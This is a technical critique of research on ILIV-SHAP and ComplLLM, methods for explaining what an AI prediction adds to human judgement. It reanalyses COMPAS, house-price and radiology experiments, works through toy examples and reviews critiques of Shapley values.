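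The definition also covers false readings. Suppose the barometer reads low and someone reports it as high. On "likely" days, the decision-maker then leaves the umbrella at home despite a 90% chance of rain, and loses 90 points on average instead of 5. Over all days with a low reading, the false report has an ILIV of −85/3 ≈ −28.33. ILIV-SHAP uses such counterfactual values.

### Dividing the value among features

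ILIV-SHAP starts from the averaged predictions that SHAP uses to leave features out. It estimates how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they saw each average instead of the model's actual prediction. A feature gets a high score if including it changes the displayed number in a way that leads to better decisions.

Write *f*(*x*) for the actual prediction and *f̄*(*S*) for the prediction averaged over all features outside the set *S*. Putting ILIV in place of the prediction in the Shapley formula gives

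$$\phi_j^{\mathrm{ILIV}}=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\ldots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Bigl[\mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(\bar f(S\cup\{j\});D\bigr)-\mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(\bar f(S);D\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The scores use the same weights as SHAP and have some of the same properties. Two features that contribute equally to the information value get equal scores, and the scores add up to a fixed total. Software can also estimate the scores by sampling, as it does for SHAP.

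Estimating ILIV requires the same two fitted predictors as ACIV. Guo and colleagues' algorithm scores the resulting decisions on recorded cases that received the same prediction, then averages the differences. A model with many features may rarely give exactly the same prediction twice, so the average may depend on the outcome of a single case. Grouping similar predictions would make the estimate steadier, but it would then describe the group rather than the individual prediction.

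### COMPAS and the defendant with one prior offence

The demonstration takes its human judgements from an experiment with laypeople, reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020). The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, which for COMPAS gave age, gender, current charge and number of past arrests. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would be arrested again within two years, on a 30-point scale. They earned one dollar plus a bonus of up to five dollars that depended on their Brier score.

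With this information, people did almost as well as the algorithms. In predicting rearrest for any crime, participants classified 62% of defendants correctly without feedback and 64% with it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for Lin and colleagues' own statistical model. Of these defendants, 48% were rearrested.

Only 11% of people were rearrested for violent crime. COMPAS was 89% accurate at predicting this, while participants without feedback were only 60% accurate because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate. Much of that gap would not count towards ILIV, because the ideal decision-maker corrects for the overestimates before adding the model's prediction.

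Guo and colleagues combined lay judgements with data on what they describe as 9,269 defendants. They trained a model on 6,488 of these and tested it on the other 2,781, where it reached an AUC of 0.84. They then compared SHAP with ILIV-SHAP for individual defendants.

In one case the defendant had one prior offence. According to SHAP, this lowered the predicted risk by 0.139, the second-largest effect of any feature. The prior count's ILIV-SHAP score was only about +0.007. The researchers conclude that the prior count changed the prediction considerably without making it much more accurate. A user who saw only the SHAP scores might have spent time trying to understand how the model used the prior count, for little benefit.

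The contrast is smaller than it looks, because 0.139 is a change in probability and 0.007 is a change in payoff. If the payoff is the Brier score, as in the paper's X-ray and deepfake demonstrations, someone whose estimate is off by 0.139 gains 0.139² = 0.019 from a full correction. The prior count's 0.007 is more than a third of that gain, although it is only about a twentieth of 0.139.

Across all defendants, short records of prior offences mostly lower the prediction and long ones mostly raise it, judging by their SHAP scores. ILIV-SHAP scores have no such simple pattern, since some long records add to the information value of the prediction and others reduce it. Users therefore cannot tell from the SHAP scores or the features themselves where a prediction is informative.

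The AUC of 0.84 may be too high. Lin and colleagues' participants judged only 1,000 COMPAS defendants, in 10,500 responses, so the 9,269 rows cannot all be different people. Each row is more likely to be one participant's judgement of one defendant. If Guo and colleagues assigned rows to training and testing at random, many defendants would appear in both, and the model could do well by memorising their outcomes. It would then seem to add more to lay judgement than it would for new defendants. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model on 6,214 other people.

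Their experiment also included material that might have suited the method better. For two groups of offenders outside the COMPAS data, some participants read descriptions with ten risk factors, such as employment and substance use. They ranked offenders by risk little better than participants who had read shorter descriptions, while a statistical model improved when given the same additional information. In one of these offender groups, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 80% for the half that the model rated riskiest. Participants had read the relevant facts but not used them well, and an explanation of complementary information should help in that situation.

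### An example to check by hand

It is hard to check with recorded data whether ILIV-SHAP picks out the right features, because nobody knows exactly what the participants had taken into account. A small invented example makes this check possible. Neither the example nor the conclusions drawn from it appear in Guo and colleagues' paper.

Suppose a defendant has two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance of rearrest is 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4B, and the model reports exactly that chance. The person knows A but not B and makes the best estimate they can. For a defendant with A = B = 1, the model predicts 0.9. The person estimates 0.7, the average of the chance if B were 0 (0.5) and the chance if B were 1 (0.9).

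SHAP starts from the average prediction of 0.5. Learning either feature raises the prediction to 0.7, and then learning the other raises it to 0.9. SHAP therefore assigns 0.2 to each feature.

Under the Brier score, reporting *q* when the true chance is *p* lowers the expected score by (*p* − *q*)² compared with reporting *p*. Here the person's estimate of 0.7 scores 0.87 on average and the model's 0.9 scores 0.91, so the ILIV of the prediction is 0.04. The person's estimate is off by 0.2 for every combination of features, so the ILIV is always 0.04 and the ACIV is 0.04 too.

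Computing ILIV-SHAP scores also requires knowing what the decision-maker would do after seeing 0.5 or 0.7. The simplest assumption is that the fitted belief follows the number shown.

| Features included | Number shown | Average payoff | ILIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| A only, or B only | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Feature A adds 0.12 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, for an average of 0.08. B's average is also 0.08. ILIV-SHAP therefore gives A half the credit, even though the person already knows A and everything the advice adds comes from B.

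This happens because a feature's score depends on how much more useful it makes the displayed number, whether or not the feature is new to the person. ILIV subtracts 0.87, the payoff the person could achieve alone, in every row of the table, so the 0.87 cancels out when the formula takes differences between rows. The person's judgement can still affect the scores by changing how the ideal decision-maker responds to the displayed number, but here the model already includes everything the person knows, so the ideal decision-maker ignores the judgement. The scores would be 0.08 and 0.08 whether the person knew only B or nothing at all.

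The Shapley version of ACIV, applied to one case, gives the expected answer. It treats A and B as signals and calculates how much each would add if someone told the person its value, instead of altering the model's prediction. Learning A adds nothing and learning B adds 0.04, whichever comes first, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.04.

That calculation also has a drawback, because it explains the value of the features, not the value of the model's prediction. If the model ignored B, B would still get 0.04, and a user might wrongly believe that the prediction reflected B. A designer would have to combine the two approaches, for example by highlighting only features that the model uses and that would also add to the person's judgement.

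### The base term

The two ILIV-SHAP scores in the example add up to 0.16, four times the ILIV of 0.04. They start from the ILIV of the average prediction, −0.12, and cover the whole distance up to 0.04. In general,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j^{\mathrm{ILIV}}=\mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(f(x);D\bigr)-\mathrm{ILIV}^{f(x)}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)];D\bigr)$$

The April 2025 preprint by Guo and colleagues includes the last term, but the summary in a later version omits it and gives the sum as the information value of the prediction. The difference matters most for a defendant with A = 1 and B = 0. The model's prediction is 0.5, the person's estimate is still 0.7, and the advice is worth 0.04 as before. But 0.5 is also the model's average prediction, so the base term is also 0.04, which leaves nothing to divide.

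| Method | A = 1, B = 1: score for A | Score for B | A = 1, B = 0: score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| ILIV-SHAP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Features as signals | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the defendant with A = 1 and B = 0, ordinary SHAP is more helpful than ILIV-SHAP. It at least shows that B lowered the prediction, which is what the person needs to learn, while ILIV-SHAP gives zero for both A and B.

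The base term also affects how people should read the charts. Guo and colleagues present the scores in a waterfall plot, which starts at a base value and adds one bar for each feature. They treat the distance from start to end, which is the sum of the scores, as the amount the prediction adds to human judgement. In the example, that distance would be 0.16 for one defendant and 0 for the other, although the advice is worth 0.04 to the person judging the case both times. The end point would give the correct figure.

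They also expect ILIV to rise, or at least not fall, as the average includes more features, and therefore expect sampling to give steadier estimates for ILIV-SHAP than for SHAP. The defendant with A = 1 and B = 0 is a counterexample. Including A changes the displayed number from 0.5 to 0.7, which is further from the truth, and ILIV falls from 0.04 to 0. Including more features gives more information about the prediction, but an average that includes only some of them can still be more misleading than no information about the case.

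### Numbers the model never outputs

The model in the example outputs only 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so there are no records of defendants with a prediction of 0.7. The fitted predictor has to extrapolate the rearrest rate at that value. This does not affect the scores for the defendant with both features, because A and B are interchangeable for that defendant and must get equal shares.

It makes a large difference when the features have unequal effects. Suppose the chance of rearrest is 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B. For a defendant with both features, the prediction is still 0.9, but a person who knows only A estimates 0.75. The average prediction is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 0.75 when only A is known and 0.65 when only B is known. The model never outputs any of these values. When the person estimates 0.75, the model's prediction is always either 0.6 or 0.9.

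One fitted predictor might follow the number shown. Another might treat every number above 0.7 as 0.9 and every lower number as 0.6. Both are exactly right for every prediction that such a person could actually see, so no test on past cases could tell them apart. With the predictor that follows the number, ILIV-SHAP gives 0.10 to A and 0.06 to B, the only feature the person lacks. With the stepped predictor, it gives 0.09 to A and 0 to B.

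Stepped predictors are common. Gradient boosting, which Guo and colleagues found best calibrated on the X-ray data, usually combines many decision trees that split their inputs at fixed points. With many trees the steps become small, and with many features the model's real outputs lie closer together, so the problem may be less severe in practice. Comparing scores from several predictors would show whether it is.

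### Features that play no part in the prediction

The older dispute about whether Shapley values are suitable for explanations at all also applies to ILIV-SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features that guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary features, and irrelevant otherwise.

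One of their examples is a rule with three yes-or-no inputs, in which the first determines whether the output copies the second or the third. A court might use a rule of this form that flags defendants with a prior record if they are under 25, and defendants without one if they face a drug charge. The rule would not flag a 40-year-old with a prior record and a drug charge. The record and the age guarantee that result, so the drug charge is irrelevant.

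If all eight combinations of inputs are equally common, the Shapley formula gives −0.375 to age, −0.25 to the prior record and +0.125 to the drug charge. The drug charge gets a positive score because it raises the average prediction when the record is unknown. In this case, the two relevant features at least have larger absolute scores. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

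A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure how the expected prediction changes as someone learns the features in a random order, and that the drug charge does make a difference along the way. This is reasonable as mathematics, but it does not help a judge who has the whole file. The judge already knows about the prior record, and an explanation that highlights the drug charge draws attention to something that could not have changed the result.

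ILIV-SHAP has the same problem. If a person knows nothing about the defendants and always answers 50%, and the fitted belief again follows the number shown, age gets 0.240, the prior record 0.146 and the drug charge −0.135. The drug charge is irrelevant, but its score is almost as large in magnitude as the record's, and the negative sign suggests that the charge made the prediction less useful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ILIV-SHAP does not resolve the foundational problems of SHAP, and describe it as a demonstration of how explanations can use information value.

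Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values, using classifiers simple enough for exact calculation. The software's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact one. Anyone who applies the same sampling methods to ILIV-SHAP should therefore check them against exact scores where possible. With six features, exact calculation is easy because there are only 64 sets to evaluate.

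As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that lists every set of features sufficient for the prediction and gives irrelevant features a score of zero. It is slow to compute for complex models. It would also take no account of the person's judgement, since a feature can be essential to the prediction and already familiar to every reader.

### Whose judgement the scores describe

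Like ACIV, ILIV-SHAP needs records of unaided human judgements. In the COMPAS demonstration, online workers made those judgements after reading a few facts about each defendant, so the scores describe what the prediction adds to the workers' judgement. A judge who has read the file and heard the lawyers may know much more, or may miss different things.

Collecting the same data from judges would be difficult because a judge's decision to release or detain someone is not a probability, and courts observe rearrests only among people they release. Lin and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions could require judges to record their own risk estimates and then tell the judges what happened, so that they could learn from their mistakes. These records would also provide much of what ILIV-SHAP needs.

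Even with records from judges, the scores would describe judges in general, because the formula averages over the judgements that people made in cases with the same prediction. As with SHAP, a judge who estimates the risk at 20% would see the same scores as one who estimates it at 60%.

The average over a group can be wrong for everyone in it. In the example where A and B have equal effects, suppose that half of the people in the records know only A and the other half know only B. For a defendant with both features, everyone estimates 0.7. Valuing the features as signals gave the right answer for one person, but here it gives 0.02 to each feature. The explanation therefore presents A and B as equally useful, although each person already knows one and needs the other.

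One remedy would be to use only past cases in which the person's judgement was close to the current one. This would separate the judge who estimates 20% from the judge who estimates 60%, but it would not help in the example, where everyone gives the same estimate for different reasons. Another remedy would be to fit the predictors to each person separately, but Lin and colleagues' participants made only 50 judgements each, which is very little data for estimating how a person's judgement, a model's prediction and the outcome vary together.

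Judgements also change. Participants who received feedback became less likely to predict rearrest as the experiment went on. People who use a model every day may learn from it too, and scores based on their earlier judgements would then direct them to information they had already begun to use.

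## House prices: the experiment that tested the explanation on people

To test ILIV-SHAP on people, Guo and colleagues asked participants to guess house prices from six facts, but made two of the facts unreadable. One model used those two facts and another did not. If ILIV-SHAP works, it should help people advised by the first model, because that model's estimates contain information they could not have worked out.

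The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They predicted that people would make better decisions with the model that had more complementary information. They also predicted that, with this model, ILIV-SHAP would do better than an ordinary SHAP table or no explanation.

### Six facts, two of them disguised

The 421 participants lived in the United States and came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each first guessed the prices of 12 houses from a dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa, without help. They then went through the same houses again, saw a model's estimate for each, and could revise their guess. This produced 5,052 pairs of guesses.

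Four of the facts had ordinary names: year of construction, living area above ground, number of cars the garage could hold and number of fireplaces. Participants saw the other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of the house's material and finish, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with rescaled values such as 380 and 100.

The published screens suggest how the features were coded. Feature Y takes the values 100, 120, 140 and 160, which would fit a rating out of ten multiplied by 20. Feature X would fit the number of years from the last remodelling to 2025, also multiplied by 20. For example, a house built in 2007 has a value of 360, which is 18 years times 20. Hardly any participant could have worked this out, so they could not use the information on the screen.

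The researchers trained the high-ACIV model on all six features, with random noise added to them, and the low-ACIV model on only the four readable features. The noise cancelled the accuracy that the two extra features would normally add, and the models' average errors were 14.30% and 14.51% of the sale price. Without the noise, any benefit of the high-ACIV model might have come from better predictions.

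The noise also gave participants something to contribute, because they could see the exact living area and year of construction, while the high-ACIV model had learned from noisy versions of both. The low-ACIV model used the same four facts that participants could read, so it could add only a better estimate of how those facts relate to price.

Participants earned three dollars plus a bonus that depended on the mean squared error (MSE) of all 24 guesses, in dollars:

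$$\text{bonus}=3.00-\frac{\text{MSE}}{3\times10^{9}}$$

A participant whose guesses were always off by $50,000 would get a bonus of $2.17, and one whose guesses were always off by about $95,000 would get nothing. The first round counted too, so people had a reason to take their unaided guesses seriously. But the reward for using the advice well was small. Reducing every second-round error from $50,000 to $47,500 would have earned a participant about four cents more.

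The bonus rewarded low squared error, but the researchers measured success by percentage error, which is not a proper score. Suppose a participant thinks a house is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $200,000. A guess of $150,000 gives the best expected bonus but has an average percentage error of 37.5%, compared with 25% for a guess of $100,000. An explanation that merely made people guess lower could therefore appear to improve their judgement.

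### What participants saw

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two models and one of three displays. The simplest showed the six facts, the model's estimate, the participant's first guess and a slider for making a second guess. The second added a SHAP table showing each feature's effect on the estimate in dollars.

The ILIV-SHAP display used the same kind of table of dollar effects, but it ranked the features by how much complementary information the estimate drew from them and highlighted those above a threshold. A one-sentence note explained that the model got complementary information from the highlighted features. The display did not show the ILIV-SHAP scores themselves, so the experiment tested only the ordering, the highlighting and the note.

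To calculate the scores, the researchers used guesses they had collected earlier from other people on Prolific with the same set-up. The highlights therefore reflected what that earlier group had missed and did not depend on the participant's own guess.

For the house built in 1900, the ILIV-SHAP table ranked Feature Y first, as intended, although the missing fireplace had lowered the estimate by more than twice as much. Feature X, the other disguised feature, ranked only fifth. With the low-ACIV model, the table for a house built in 1941 ranked the year of construction first and Features X and Y last, with effects of zero dollars, because that model did not use them.

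The dollar effects on the published screens do not add up as SHAP scores should. Subtracting a house's effects from its estimate should give the model's average prediction, which is the same for every house. But the result is 157,200 dollars for the house from 1900 and 229,400 dollars for the house from 2007, which the same model valued at 286,100 dollars. The "SHAP" condition may not have shown people standard SHAP scores, perhaps because the software converted the effects from another scale, so it may not be a fair test of SHAP.

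### The effect on errors

The outcome measure was the reduction in absolute percentage error between the two rounds. If someone's first guess is off by 30% of the sale price and their second by 24%, the reduction is six percentage points. The table gives the average reduction for each condition, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Advice from | No explanation | SHAP | ILIV-SHAP and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
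| High-ACIV model | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Low-ACIV model | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the high-ACIV model, participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved by 1.06 points more than those who saw only SHAP and 0.98 points more than those who saw no explanation. One point is $1,600 on a $160,000 house. Most of the improvement came from the estimate itself, which reduced errors by about six points without any explanation.

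Guo and colleagues compared the averages with Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (here four), the p-values were 0.002 for the comparison with SHAP and 0.010 for the comparison with no explanation.

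With the low-ACIV model, the order was reversed. Participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved by 0.91 points less than those who saw SHAP and by 1.02 points less than those who saw no explanation. The paper's table of tests leaves out these two comparisons. Applying the same test to the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.012 and 0.003. Multiplying them by six, to correct for all six comparisons, gives about 0.07 and 0.02. By these tests, the evidence that ILIV-SHAP was worse than no explanation with the low-ACIV model is nearly as strong as the evidence that it was better with the other model.

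Across both models, the average reduction in error was 6.14 points with ILIV-SHAP, 6.03 with SHAP and 6.15 with no explanation. Based on these results, a company could not expect any gain from adding ILIV-SHAP without first checking how much complementary information its model had. Guo and colleagues report in their abstract "reliably greater reductions in error" with ILIV-SHAP than with ordinary SHAP, but this applies only to the high-ACIV model.

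Guo and colleagues argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can only help people use information that their decisions do not already reflect. The low-ACIV model offered little such information, which would explain why ILIV-SHAP did not help with it. Any harm is harder to explain, but it might come from the highlights. If the software highlights the year of construction as a source of the model's new information, people may give the year more weight even though they had already taken it into account. The experiment did not test this possibility.

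### Whether the high-ACIV model gave better advice

The evidence for the first preregistered prediction was weaker than for the second. On average across the three displays, participants with the high-ACIV model improved by about 6.25 points and those with the low-ACIV model by about 5.96. The p-value for this difference is 0.555 after correction and about 0.14 before.

Even that small lead comes entirely from the ILIV-SHAP condition. Participants with the low-ACIV model improved more both without an explanation (6.33 points against 5.96) and with SHAP (6.22 against 5.88). Neither difference is significant, with p-values of about 0.25 and 0.30 before correction, but there is no sign that the model with more complementary information was more useful in either condition.

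This weakens the case for choosing a model by its ACIV alone. ACIV describes what an ideal reader could gain from the advice, but participants could not tell which part of an estimate came from Features X and Y. The noise may also have made some of the high-ACIV model's estimates look wrong to people who could see the exact facts. But the result fits the argument for ILIV-SHAP quite well, because people seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the screen showed where it was.

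### Time spent and closeness to the advice

The highlights did not significantly increase the time people spent, so there is little evidence that they helped by making people work longer. The researchers also measured how far the revised guesses were from the model's estimate and from the participant's first guess, both as a share of the sale price.

| Condition | Average duration (minutes) | Distance from the estimate | Distance from the first guess |
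|---|---|---|---|
| High-ACIV, ILIV-SHAP and SHAP | 23.3 | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| High-ACIV, SHAP | 21.3 | 21.1% | 42.7% |
| High-ACIV, no explanation | 22.4 | 22.6% | 36.7% |
| Low-ACIV, ILIV-SHAP and SHAP | 22.2 | 20.6% | 45.8% |
| Low-ACIV, SHAP | 23.1 | 20.3% | 45.6% |
| Low-ACIV, no explanation | 22.5 | 25.9% | 43.4% |

The researchers conclude that SHAP alone drew people towards the model's estimate and that ILIV-SHAP did not. The averages support this only for the high-ACIV model. With the low-ACIV model, people ended up almost equally close to the estimate whether they saw ILIV-SHAP or SHAP alone.

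A few extreme answers seem to have affected the averages, and the middle half of the answers fits the researchers' conclusion better. For both models, these answers differed from the estimate by about 3% to 26% of the price, whether people saw ILIV-SHAP or no explanation. With SHAP alone, they differed by about 2% to 22%.

With the low-ACIV model, the ILIV-SHAP and SHAP groups moved equally far from their first guesses and ended up equally close to the advice, but their reported improvements differed by 0.91 points. If ILIV-SHAP did harm, it must have changed which houses people revised or in which direction, without changing how much they revised overall.

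### Whether people beat the model

The reduction in error compares people with their own first guesses, so it does not show whether they did better than the model alone. The distances in the table partly answer that question. If a guess differs from an estimate by 30.3% of the price, and the estimate is off by 14.5%, the guess must be off by at least 15.8%. The same is true of averages.

In the most successful condition, the high-ACIV model with ILIV-SHAP, the participants' average error was therefore at least 15.8%, compared with at most 14.5% for the model. This assumes that the model was about as accurate on the participants' houses as it was overall. If so, participants in this group would have had a lower average error by copying every estimate. Extreme answers may account for much of the difference, and a typical participant may have done better. For the other five groups, the same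 calculation gives a minimum error below 12%, which is too low to show whether copying the model would have reduced their average error.

The result resembles those of the older studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised, in which explanations improved people's decisions but the model alone would have done better. ILIV-SHAP may have helped people use the advice, but the experiment provided no evidence of complementary performance.

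### How much depends on the analysis

A preprint from May 2025 gives different estimates for the same 421 people, presumably because the analysis differed. For the high-ACIV model, it reports reductions of 7.11 points with ILIV-SHAP, 5.20 with SHAP and 6.50 with no explanation.

The only clear result in both versions is that ILIV-SHAP did better than SHAP with the high-ACIV model. In the preprint, the intervals for ILIV-SHAP (6.57 to 7.65) and no explanation (5.86 to 7.14) overlap considerably. SHAP appeared to do harm in the preprint, with a reduction 1.30 points smaller than with no explanation, but the gap is only 0.08 points in the final version.

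The apparent harm with the low-ACIV model is also missing from the preprint, where participants who saw ILIV-SHAP with that model improved by 5.83 points, compared with 5.65 for all participants who used the model. The other two groups must therefore have averaged about 5.6, slightly less than the ILIV-SHAP group. Because the result changed direction when researchers reanalysed the same answers, it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

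A more serious problem is that the preprint's printed regression formula has no term that lets the change between rounds differ by condition. It predicts each guess's percentage error only from the condition, the round and the participant. Under this formula, advice must shrink the spread of people's errors by the same proportion in every group. The estimated reductions can still differ, but mainly because some groups made larger errors across both rounds, and the same proportional reduction removes more percentage points from a larger error.

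This can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose two groups start with a typical error of 30%. A good explanation lowers the first group's error to 20%, and a poor one lowers the second group's to 25%. The true reductions are 10 and 5 points, but the formula would estimate about 7 points for the first group and 8 for the second, because the second group made larger errors overall.

The researchers may have fitted a different formula from the one they printed, and they may have corrected it for the final version. But the standard deviations in the final version, between 6.4 and 7.5 points, suggest that its figures are also predictions from a regression. In every condition, a quarter of the revised guesses differed from the first guess by at least 48% of the sale price. Someone whose first guess is 50% too high and whose revised guess is exactly right reduces the error by 50 points,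 which is more than six standard deviations above the average. If such changes were at all common, individual reductions would vary far more than the published standard deviations show. If the figures are predictions, the intervals are probably too narrow and the p-values too small, including those calculated above for the low-ACIV model.

The tests also treat all 5,052 pairs of guesses as independent, although each person contributed 12. People who use advice well on one house probably use it well on others. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.1, those 12 pairs would carry about as much information as six independent ones. With the high-ACIV model, the p-values for the benefit of ILIV-SHAP, corrected for four tests, would then rise to about 0.07 against SHAP and 0.15 against no explanation.

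The evidence for a difference between the two models would be stronger. The advantage of ILIV-SHAP over SHAP was 1.97 points greater with the high-ACIV model than with the low-ACIV one, and under the same assumption the p-value for that contrast would be about 0.005 before any correction. This calculation still relies on the published standard deviations. A more convincing analysis would use the raw guesses to calculate each participant's average change in error, then compare those averages between conditions.

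### What the disguised features leave open

Guo and colleagues write that the study validates the effectiveness of both ILIV-SHAP and their wider framework. However, they disguised two features to ensure that one model had information people lacked. This is a sensible way to test whether the explanation can work at all, but it gives little indication of how often a real model would have such an advantage or how large it would be.

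Disguising the two features also makes simpler explanations possible. Every participant lacked the same two facts for every house, so a fixed sentence could have told them that the model could use Features X and Y and they could not. Writing it would require no records of human judgement and no Shapley values. Without a condition that includes this sentence, the experiment cannot show that people benefited from an explanation calculated separately for each house. The researchers could also have helped participants by giving the two features their real names.

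The experiment also had no condition with arbitrary highlights. People may pay more attention to a table when some rows stand out, or may trust a model more when a note says it has additional information. The low-ACIV groups are a partial check, because they saw the same kind of display and did not benefit. But the software highlighted different features for them, and possibly fewer. A better control would use the high-ACIV model with the same note and highlight the same number of features at random.

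The participants were members of the public, and the researchers chose house prices because the task required no special knowledge. The dataset dates from 2011, so people who had current prices in mind may have guessed too high for most houses. Any reasonable estimate from the model would correct that mistake, whichever features the model used. This may partly explain why even participants with the low-ACIV model and no explanation improved by more than six points. Neither ACIV nor ILIV includes this kind of correction.

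Estate agents would know local prices and would often have seen inside the house. They might have judged the quality of the finish themselves, so a company would need new scores based on the agents' unaided estimates.

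## Radiology reports and content moderation: language models that name what a recommendation missed

In the house-price experiment, the model had information that participants lacked, but often the person has more information than the model. For example, a doctor may get a risk estimate from a model that saw only an X-ray, and also have the radiologist's report. The doctor then has to work out which findings in the report the estimate already reflects. *ComplLLM*, by Ziyang Guo, Jason Hartline and colleagues, describes how to train a language model to pick out the findings it does not reflect. The language model produces a short list of findings, such as "positive pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), that can give the doctor a reason to depart from the estimate.

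People are bad at telling what an AI's advice adds to their own judgement. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes two biases in people who read chest X-rays with AI help. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. When the AI was uncertain, its help made them less accurate. A list of what the prediction leaves out might reduce the second bias.

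### What a finding adds to a recommendation

The complementary value of a list of findings is the difference between two rational benchmarks:

$$\text{complementary value}=R(Z\cup F)-R(Z)$$

Here *Z* is the recommendation and *F* is the list that the language model writes after reading the text and the recommendation. This is ACIV with the recommendation in place of the person's decisions. A finding that the recommendation fully reflects gets no credit, whereas ILIV-SHAP can give credit to a feature the person already knows.

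### From reports to training targets

The method needs past cases with a text, a recommendation and a known outcome. It has five steps:

1. **List candidates.** Qwen3-8B, a small language model with downloadable weights, reads each text seven times and lists the findings in it. The researchers drop findings that come up too rarely.
2. **Label every text.** The same model goes through the list and marks which findings each text contains. In radiology, "present", "absent" and "uncertain" count as separate findings.
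3. **Estimate how findings relate to the truth.** A regression starts with the recommendation, adds whichever finding most improves its predictions, and stops when the improvement becomes too small. It then tries pairs of the findings it has chosen.
4. **Choose a target for each case.** Among the findings in the text, the method selects the smallest set that gives the highest payoff for the known outcome. If no set beats the recommendation by a minimum margin, the target is an empty list.
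5. **Train.** Qwen3-8B first learns to reproduce the targets (supervised fine-tuning), then improves by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

The third step would miss the two coins from the XOR example, because it tries pairs only among findings that help on their own.

In one of the paper's tests, the researchers generated artificial diagnoses from a formula in which a pleural effusion multiplies the odds of heart disease by 5.1 and edema (here, fluid in the lungs) multiplies them by 6.3. The recommendation left out both findings. If it gives a patient a 30% risk and the report mentions both findings, the full formula gives a risk of 93%, so the artificial diagnosis is positive.

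| Findings on the list | Estimated risk | Yes-or-no answer | Brier payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | wrong | 0.51 |
| Pleural effusion | 69% | right | 0.90 |
| Edema | 73% | right | 0.93 |
| Both | 93% | right | 1.00 |

If the payoff is accuracy, the smallest best set contains only one of the findings, because either alone corrects the answer, whereas the best set under the Brier score contains both. The researchers evaluate their lists by accuracy, but the Brier score would better serve a doctor who wants to know everything the recommendation missed.

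### What the reward teaches

During reinforcement learning, the model writes 12 lists for each case, and training makes the lists that score above the group's average more likely. A list's reward is the payoff it adds to the recommendation, divided by the payoff the target list adds. With the Brier score, a list containing only edema would earn 0.86 in the example. A list earns zero if it includes any finding that is not in the text. If the target list is empty, an empty list earns 1 and any other earns zero.

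An invented finding therefore earns no reward, but when there was something to report, it is penalized no more than an empty list. A real finding can score lower than an invented one. If the report contained something that lowered the estimate to 20%, naming only that finding would earn −0.31, because the patient has the disease.

Using known outcomes to set the target can teach the model to omit useful findings if the Brier score replaces accuracy. Suppose a finding should raise a patient's risk from 30% to 45%. For the 45% of such patients who have the disease, the target includes the finding. For the other 55%, the finding moved the estimate away from the actual outcome, so the target is empty. Naming the finding earns 0.45 on average and omitting it earns 0.55, so the model would learn to omit it, although an ideal decision-maker would want to know. Accuracy doesn't create this conflict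 here, because 30% and 45% both lead to the answer "no". The paper does not discuss this effect, but it would matter to anyone who replaced accuracy with a proper score for probabilities.

Training on four high-end graphics processors took about an hour and a half for fine-tuning and 30 hours for reinforcement learning per dataset. Fine-tuning alone did about as well as the two together on the artificial diagnoses, but slightly worse and with more variation on real data.

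### Recovering edema and pleural effusion

Because the researchers had removed edema and pleural effusion from the recommendation, they knew what a good method should find. They compared ComplLLM with four other methods. Two prompted the untrained Qwen3-8B, one with no examples and the other with three. BERTopic groups texts by similarity and names the topics, without using the recommendation or the outcome. HypotheSAEs searches for features of the text that predict the outcome, but doesn't use the recommendation either.

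The first score in the table measures how similar each hidden finding is to the closest of a method's findings. The second, F1, measures whether the method names the hidden findings in the right cases. F1 combines the share of the method's mentions that are correct with the share of true cases the method identifies.

| Method | Similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ComplLLM | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Prompt without examples | 0.91 | 0.42 |
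| Prompt with three examples | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| HypotheSAEs | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| BERTopic | 0.84 | 0.17 |

All five methods score well on similarity, since any list of common chest findings will include something like edema. The F1 scores are more informative, and ComplLLM's is clearly the highest. Still, its 0.67 is what a method would score if it caught two thirds of the true cases and a third of its mentions were wrong, and in this test the outcome followed exactly from the labels.

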